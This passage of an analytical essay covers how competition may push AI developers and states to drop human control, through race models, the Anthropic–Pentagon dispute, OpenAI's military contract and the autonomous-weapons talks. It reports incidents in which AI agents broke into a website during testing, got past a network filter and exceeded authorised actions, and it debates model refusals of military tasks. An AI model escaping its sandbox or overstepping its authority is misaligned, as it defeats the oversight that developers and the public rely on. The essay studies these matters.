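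A change to the worked game shows how this could happen. Suppose a disaster would hit both sides and is equally likely whether one or both drop control. If the rival has already dropped control, a company that follows adds no danger and expects 50 − F instead of 10 − F, a gain of 40 no matter how large F is. If the rival keeps control, dropping it still pays only when F is below 40. When F is very large, mutual control is therefore also stable, and a company races only if it expects its rival to.

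Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assume that a state that wins the race has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and they measure the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

Their formulas give thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states in which even a small lead in capability nearly decides the outcome. Both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

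An uneven race can end differently, with the leader pausing and the laggard continuing. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader has little to gain from hurrying, so it pauses. The laggard will probably lose, so it gambles on overtaking. The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model is more cautious, but this example assumes that the winner takes everything, as might happen between very hostile states.

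Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see the catastrophe as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but not of how much power a government would give up because of it. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

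### Rivals who can watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If both were sincere, they were describing a problem of trust, because each would support a pause if he could rely on the others to join it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two firms that can each stop racing for good. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes too long, neither may ever stop, even though both would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly. A firm that thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops will keep racing too.

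Faster news that a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. If a firm will soon hear that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, but if both firms wait, both keep racing. Stopping first becomes safe enough to be worth the risk only when news travels even faster. Partial transparency could therefore undo an agreement that had worked with less information.

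Firms that can also start again can punish each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. When it is high, keeping pace is stable but always racing is not.

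The three ranges resemble those in the worked game, where F was below 10, between 10 and 40, or above 40. In the middle range, the two companies in that game were bound to drop control, but these firms can hold back because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will see this and race in response.

Faster safety research makes holding back easier. With one set of numbers, if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries of the middle range are 0.5 and 1 on the model's scale of risk. At 90 per cent of top speed they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because cheating is more attractive when a firm can develop a system internally for a long time and build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

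These firms care only about their own profits, so in the low-risk range they race because racing is more profitable for both, even if a disaster would badly hurt outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

### A slower loss of influence

Most of these models end with a winner or a disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without either. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. Around 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and a government needs taxpayers to fund it and soldiers who will obey it.

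AI could weaken the second reason first. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. Human control can then become more expensive because fewer people can check the machine's work. In the worked game, if the cost of control rose from 10 to 30, dropping control would be the better choice whenever F was below 60 instead of 40.

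People who are no longer needed also lose their bargaining power. A strike does little harm to a company with few workers, and a government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so can listen less to their people. Automated police and armed forces would remove another check, because human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders.

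This would change the game's payoffs. Errors hurt companies partly because customers leave, courts award damages and voters demand rules. If these people lose influence, F falls, and dropping control becomes more attractive the next time a company considers it. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. People might even grow richer for a time while their influence declined, so they might not notice the loss.

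Kulveit and colleagues also argue that one part of society cannot easily fix the problems of another. For example, a government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the state for their living at a time when it needed them less.

The argument is stronger on incentives than on timing. It rests on historical comparisons and reasoning, since nobody has yet seen an economy that can do without most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while companies still needed human judgement for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

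### Objections to the models

The worked game happens once, but companies and states usually face the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose the two companies compete for a new contract each year, with F at 15 and no penalty, and each keeps control until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A company that drops control first gains 25 that year and loses 5 in every later year. Keeping control is worth it if each contest has at least an 83 per cent chance of being followed by another, which means about six contests on average. If the rival takes two years to notice, the chance must be at least 91 per cent.

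Dasdan doubts that repeated play will sustain restraint in AI, because the theory requires patient players, a contest with no known end and actions that everyone can observe. A company that expects the next system to settle the race for good has no reason to worry about later rounds, and neither does an army that expects to lose the war.

A second objection challenges the assumption that a careful company is less likely to win, since buyers may prefer a supplier whose software does not delete their files. With F at 15, neither company would drop control if that preference cut the chance of winning by doing so alone from 80 per cent to below 55 per cent. But buyers must be able to tell careful companies from careless ones, and the next contract may go to whichever company advertises human review most convincingly. Commercial evidence is needed to show how far real customers have rewarded restraint.

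Leads may also be less decisive than the models assume, which would make the prize for winning smaller. Suppose the winner of the contract gets 70 and the loser 30. If only one company drops control, it expects 62 before its losses instead of 80, and dropping control pays only if F is below 22. With F at 15, it still pays unless the prize is split more evenly than about 58 to 42. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate what a country gains by racing. Their point is stronger where a rival can soon catch up than in a battle that one side loses before it has time to adapt.

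Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The simplest models leave this out because the players choose only once, at the same time. Even talking about a race may make opponents more likely to join one. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that leaders and intellectuals may do harm by describing AI development as a winner-take-all contest.

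The last objection is to the assumption that players' beliefs about each other are fixed before they choose. These beliefs matter when mutual control is stable but needs trust, as in the game with the penalty of 30, though not in a strict prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a company that thought its rival was 90 per cent likely to keep control would keep it too. If an alarming report lowered that estimate to 80 per cent, the company would drop control, even if the report was wrong, and the rival would then have good reason to do the same.

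## What happened when developers held to limits

In the economists' games, a company that keeps human control while its rival drops it usually loses the contract. The third premise of the argument about competition is that such a company must copy its rivals or lose its influence. In 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the US military's use of its Claude models, and its rival OpenAI signed an agreement with the military. The dispute is not a pure test of competition, because a government can do far more to a supplier than buy from someone else.

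### The contract and the two refusals

Anthropic had supported US military users since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). In July 2025 it took on a Pentagon contract, worth $200 million according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

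The following winter, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It had already permitted many military uses. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among them. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relayed. RedState's account is probably more reliable, because it is a conservative outlet with little reason to flatter Anthropic.

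A military operation added to the distrust. RedState reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Defence officials then began to doubt that Claude would work when they needed it. Anthropic said in February that it had never objected to a particular operation. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since planners may hear an objection when a supplier asks whether its contract covers their operation.

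On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that, according to Anthropic, the government had never publicly applied to an American company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination, and the department ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

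### The designations in court

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company first on 26 March and then in a final ruling on 27 August. The statute before her concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by making a public example of a critic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the record for the government's justification as "slim".

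But in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", but considered the financial risk to one company less serious than having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and Freedom Bunker, again relaying CNBC, says that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations there even after the talks had collapsed.

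On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute applies to a supplier's conduct whatever its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

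Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The majority and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. According to the court's opinion, restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. Anthropic had said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Both statements could be true if Claude refused those requests for another reason, such as a general rule against helping with malware.

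Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", CNA reported. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). But on 2 December Lotshaw reported that the full court had let stand a panel ruling that favoured the administration on deportations (2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). The full court does not appear to have decided on Anthropic's petition by early December, and the designation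 remains in force.

### Who should set military limits

The government's best argument is that elected leaders answer to voters and courts for how their country uses force, while a software company answers mainly to its shareholders. A supplier that chooses which lawful operations its product will support takes part in military decisions that nobody elected it to make. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by WFMD that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

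Restrictions trained into a model are also more troublesome for a commander than ordinary contract terms. A missile maker that disapproves of a war can withhold its next delivery, but it cannot stop missiles already on a ship from launching. A model might refuse in the middle of an operation, and the commander might not have expected it. On this view, Anthropic's safeguard reduces human control, because it lets a machine refuse to carry out an officer's decision.

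Anthropic based its case against autonomous weapons on its knowledge of its own models. It said that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. A company can refuse to supply a product for a use it knows is unsafe without claiming the right to command the customer. Anthropic accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

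Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on different grounds. Claude may be quite good at the task, but the company called it a violation of fundamental rights. If the courts agreed, "all lawful uses" would already exclude it, so the exception matters only for surveillance that is legal but that Anthropic thinks should not be. The government's argument is strongest there, because the company is setting its own judgement against the legislature's. Still, companies often decline lawful business, and the government can still look for another seller.

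The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Restricting contractors also has some justification, because a model inside a contractor's component could fail in the same way as one the Pentagon runs itself. But it is hard to see why either measure needed a formal finding that the company endangers national security.

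Such a finding changes the incentives of every other supplier. In the worked game, a company keeps control if its expected loss from errors, F, is above 40. A fine of 10 on any company that keeps control would raise that threshold to 50, so a company with F at 45, which had been keeping control for its own protection, would now drop it. Penalising companies that abandon restraint can make restraint stable, but here the state penalised the company that kept it.

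### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) OpenAI said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had also refused the first two. But the published contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

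If a commander marked out an area and wanted a model to find and attack targets there, with nobody approving each attack, Anthropic's exception would forbid it. OpenAI's clause would forbid it only if a law or policy required human control in such a case. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the clause adds no significant constraint to "all lawful purposes", because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit. They quote several specialists who agree, including Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI similarly told them that, in his reading, the only real restriction beyond the law is the department's own policy, which the department can change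 at any time.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld think a court would read the contract differently. They argue that American courts normally take a reference to applicable law to mean the law in force when the contract is performed. Parties who want the law at signing to apply need a clause that says so, they argue, and the published text has none.

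Some of their precedents fit the case poorly. In one, a railway promised an injured couple free travel for life, Congress later banned free passes, and in 1911 the Supreme Court let the railway stop honouring them. This shows that a stricter law can override a contract. But the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser, and parties are generally free to agree to less than the law allows. The missing clause is a better argument, and is enough by itself to make OpenAI's reading doubtful.

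OpenAI's stronger defence is how it delivers the model. It runs the system only in the cloud and keeps control of the safety software around it. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on an "edge device", such as the computer inside a drone, and it does not install models on such devices. This argument is convincing for a drone flying through heavy jamming, because the drone could not reach a distant data centre, but less so for a weapon with a secure connection, such as a fixed missile battery on home soil.

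The company also says it will have security-cleared staff "in the loop". It describes engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the system, but doesn't say that any of them would approve individual uses. They might notice and report a forbidden use, which would provide some control, but much less than having a person in the loop for each strike.

In July OpenAI restated its position without the condition, saying its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a dispute, though, a court would presumably look to the contract before the company's description of it. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, which would put the limit in law, where the government argues on democratic grounds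 that it belongs.

The September ruling also weakens OpenAI's technical safeguards. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety software, including programs that block certain requests. If training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulation, blocking the same task with a separate program might too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's safeguards in February may not protect them, since it had once accepted a contract with Anthropic.

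Neither company's limit on weapons would prevent nominal human control. If a model produces a list of targets and an officer approves each one after a 20-second check, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, a person still makes every decision. Anthropic's exception would not apply because the weapon is not fully autonomous. OpenAI's clause would not apply either, because the system would not be directing weapons independently. The most public dispute yet over human control of military AI was therefore about whether a person must be present, and it hardly addressed whether that person could change the outcome.

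### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Losing the Pentagon contract did Anthropic little direct damage. The company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was 14 billion dollars in February, according to a May 2026 note by the programmer Simon Willison on its Series H funding announcement. Even if Anthropic had earned all 200 million dollars of the contract in one year, that would have been about 1.4 per cent of the run rate. Anthropic told investors in its stock market prospectus that government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

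Anthropic nevertheless says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If so, nearly all of the loss must have come from commercial customers, such as defence contractors that stopped using Claude or firms that feared trouble with the government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic has a reason to estimate its losses high, because it is asking a court to lift the designation.

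Anthropic's revenue still rose steeply. Willison recorded a run rate of more than 47 billion dollars by May, over three times the February figure. On 19 November the company raised 81 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Its shares had sold for 83 dollars in the offering and closed their first day at 97.17, but were trading at about 87 before the market opened that morning.

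The figures don't show whether customers rewarded Anthropic for its stand, because they cover only what happened after the refusal, not what would have happened without it. Anthropic could have lost a lot of sales and still grown rapidly. If the dispute had cost it 3 billion dollars a year in sales, for example, its run rate in May would have been 50 billion without the dispute, rather than 47 billion. Some customers may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, but many others probably chose it because it wrote good code.

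The courts also reduced the punishment. Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, blocked the wider government ban, so for most of the time between February and May Anthropic did not face all the measures Trump and Hegseth had announced. A company without the money for two lawsuits, or with a less sympathetic judge, might have fared much worse.

Above all, Anthropic could do without the customer it was refusing. A defence supplier that earned 80 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon could not have held out for long, however strongly its managers felt about autonomous weapons. The third premise may therefore be true only of companies that depend on one buyer.

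A government can quickly interrupt a supplier's commercial business, even when the supplier has many buyers. Mint reports that in June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. Mint does not connect the episode to the Pentagon dispute.

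The premise is about influence, and Anthropic lost most of its influence over how the US military uses AI, though it kept its place in the market. Michael said in November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". The department can use other companies' models for the two purposes Anthropic refused, within whatever limits those companies manage to keep. The Pentagon certainly changed suppliers because of Anthropic's refusal, but it may not be acting any differently.

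Anthropic won some support within the industry. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief for Anthropic, as did several trade associations. OpenAI signed with the government, but also told it that OpenAI opposed the designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

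### Promises that depend on rivals

In the same week that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

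Anthropic's change supports the third premise much better than the Pentagon dispute does. The company replaced its promise of unilateral restraint with restraint that depends on how close its rivals are. No customer had demanded the change, and no government had threatened the company over it.

Two reasonable arguments support the new version. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the most advanced systems will come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the careful one will have less influence over laws and industry practice. A company that would break its pledge under pressure is also more honest if it says so beforehand. But the pledge now lapses when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions.

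Other developers have kept the right to relax their safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception.

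A company that follows a careless rival adds little further danger, as in the version of the worked game where a disaster would hit everyone. But each company that relaxes its rules gives the others grounds to relax theirs. If five developers all have a clause allowing this, one careless release could free all five from their promises. If the promises were unconditional, four would still hold.

Clauses of this kind could also discourage a company from relaxing its safeguards first, since it would know that its rivals would respond. For that to work, developers need to judge each other's safeguards accurately. A company can test a rival's released model, but it has little way of knowing how the rival protects the models it uses internally. It would also have a commercial interest in what it concluded.

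### Pauses, a shelved model and a late start

Developers have slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

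OpenAI stopped again in September, halting one training run and saying it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in the halted run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

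OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

These decisions show that competition does not force a company to release whatever it has built. They are weaker evidence that a company will accept a loss for safety. A model that exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and a company that sold it could expect angry customers and lawsuits. In the terms of the worked game, F may have been too high. OpenAI could also sell another model in the meantime, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing on 3 September. Its position was much the same as that of a hospital that still requires a doctor's signature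 because its software is bad.

Anthropic's next decision looks more like restraint. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would last six weeks or more and that no safety or security incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well it acts as its developers intend).

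Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the closest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. How much the delay hurts Anthropic is still uncertain, because it continues to sell its existing models and had raised 81 billion dollars eleven days before the announcement. Outsiders also cannot verify that it had planned to start in November. Moving 100 engineers is harder to fake,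 since they and their colleagues would know if it had not happened.

The revised policy of February no longer included the old pledge to pause, so it does not seem to have required this delay. The delay is therefore evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. It is also easy to reverse, and Anthropic could start in January even if its safeguards had not improved.

Amodei answers the third premise with what he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that companies also compete for staff, and that skilled people prefer to work for a responsible employer. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

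This is a real pressure that the four premises leave out, and it could matter a great deal while good researchers are scarce. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that while the leading company can do the most to raise others' standards, its lead speeds up the whole field. The practices that spread most easily are probably the least burdensome. Adopting a rival's method for testing models is a much smaller burden than matching a six-week delay, and in the same essay Amodei asks for legislation to control the pace of development.

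## How restraint has fared between states

Amodei can ask Congress to slow down all his American competitors at once, because they are all subject to its laws. No legislature has authority over both the United States and Russia. A state that keeps people in control of its weapons therefore has to rely on treaties, on its rivals' own reasons for caution, or on its ability to manage if those rivals are not cautious. According to the argument's third premise, these will not be enough, and the state will end up copying its less careful rivals or losing influence to them.

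### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), a majority at that year's review conference wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this.

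An expert group later spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and finished on the night of 4 September 2026. It agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text. The final version omits earlier drafts' references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

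According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Italy's delegate said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly" under the agreed text. Limits that a commander sets in advance on area and time could count as indirect control, as they do in Wood's view. The experts therefore kept the principle of human control but dropped several requirements that would have helped outsiders judge whether a particular weapon met it.

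The review conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a Guardian article, reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so its position may have been more flexible than this list suggests.

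According to the same summary, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Its support may be limited, because Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of states in favour of new law included China "on use only", which would leave it free to develop and stockpile the weapons.

Under the compromise the conference reached, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, the Turkish outlet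 Anews reported. However, the convention's parties can adopt a binding protocol in 2028 only by consensus, so the states that blocked one this year could block it again.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. The two governments may therefore differ in how much they want an agreement, even though both opposed a binding one.

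A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and votes by majority (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support has hardly changed since 2023, when the committee passed its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, but the request is now stronger. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the committee mainly sought states' views and a report in 2023. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government can vote for one and keep all its weapons.

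### Is existing law enough?

The ICRC wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Cordula Droege, its director for international law, argued that a treaty should set red lines, above all against machines that target human beings, which she regards as a moral boundary. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Droege warned that regulation would become much harder once the weapons were on the battlefield, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

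In a joint appeal before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that the weapons could lead to unlawful killings, biased targeting and a loss of accountability, and that armies would become attached to them if diplomats waited. In September, Austria's delegate also argued that without a common rule, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

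The United States starts from the fact that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The United States sees the remaining task as explaining how these rules apply to autonomous weapons and which practical measures would help states comply. In September, its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups, and proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law, partly to build confidence. The United States has long argued that autonomous functions could spare civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate.

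American diplomats also object to the UN as a regulator. When the United States voted in 2025 against a resolution on military AI in general, it warned of "centralised control over a critical technology", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It had voted for a similar resolution the year before.

Russia rejects new rules more bluntly. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

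Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that existing law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough. The law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how long an anti-tank weapon may search a valley without supervision. If he extends the search from one hour to six because the enemy is advancing, he can argue that nothing more careful was feasible. The Americans are reasonably concerned that a rule written too early could forbid accurate weapons along with reckless ones. But voluntary exchanges of information about states' practices would do little to reassure a rival, since a state could describe only its careful ones.

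The September statements do not show whether the two governments refused because they fear each other. Neither offered to accept binding limits if the other did. If both want autonomous weapons regardless of what the other does, they would not prefer mutual restraint, so they are not in the trap the argument describes. But a government that acted out of fear would have good reason not to admit it.

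Singapore's delegate raised a different objection to an early treaty, saying it would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most capable of building these weapons. Human Rights Watch has pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which their supporters negotiated outside the Geneva convention. Russia, India and South Africa warned in September against moving the subject out of that convention.

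### Four earlier attempts

States have tried restraint with other weapons, with mixed results.

| | What states gave up | What rivals did | Could others see a breach? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | The main military powers joined | Use probably, secret stocks hardly | Yes, so far |
| **US biological weapons, 1969** | The whole offensive programme | The Soviet Union expanded its own in secret | Hardly | Yes, on the American side |
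| **Landmines, 1997** | Anti-personnel mines | Russia, China and the US stayed out | Use, usually | For most members, but five bordering Russia left |
| **US–Chinese nuclear statement, 2024** | Leaving the decision on nuclear use to AI | Both countries made it; Russia did not take part | Hardly | No known breach in two years |

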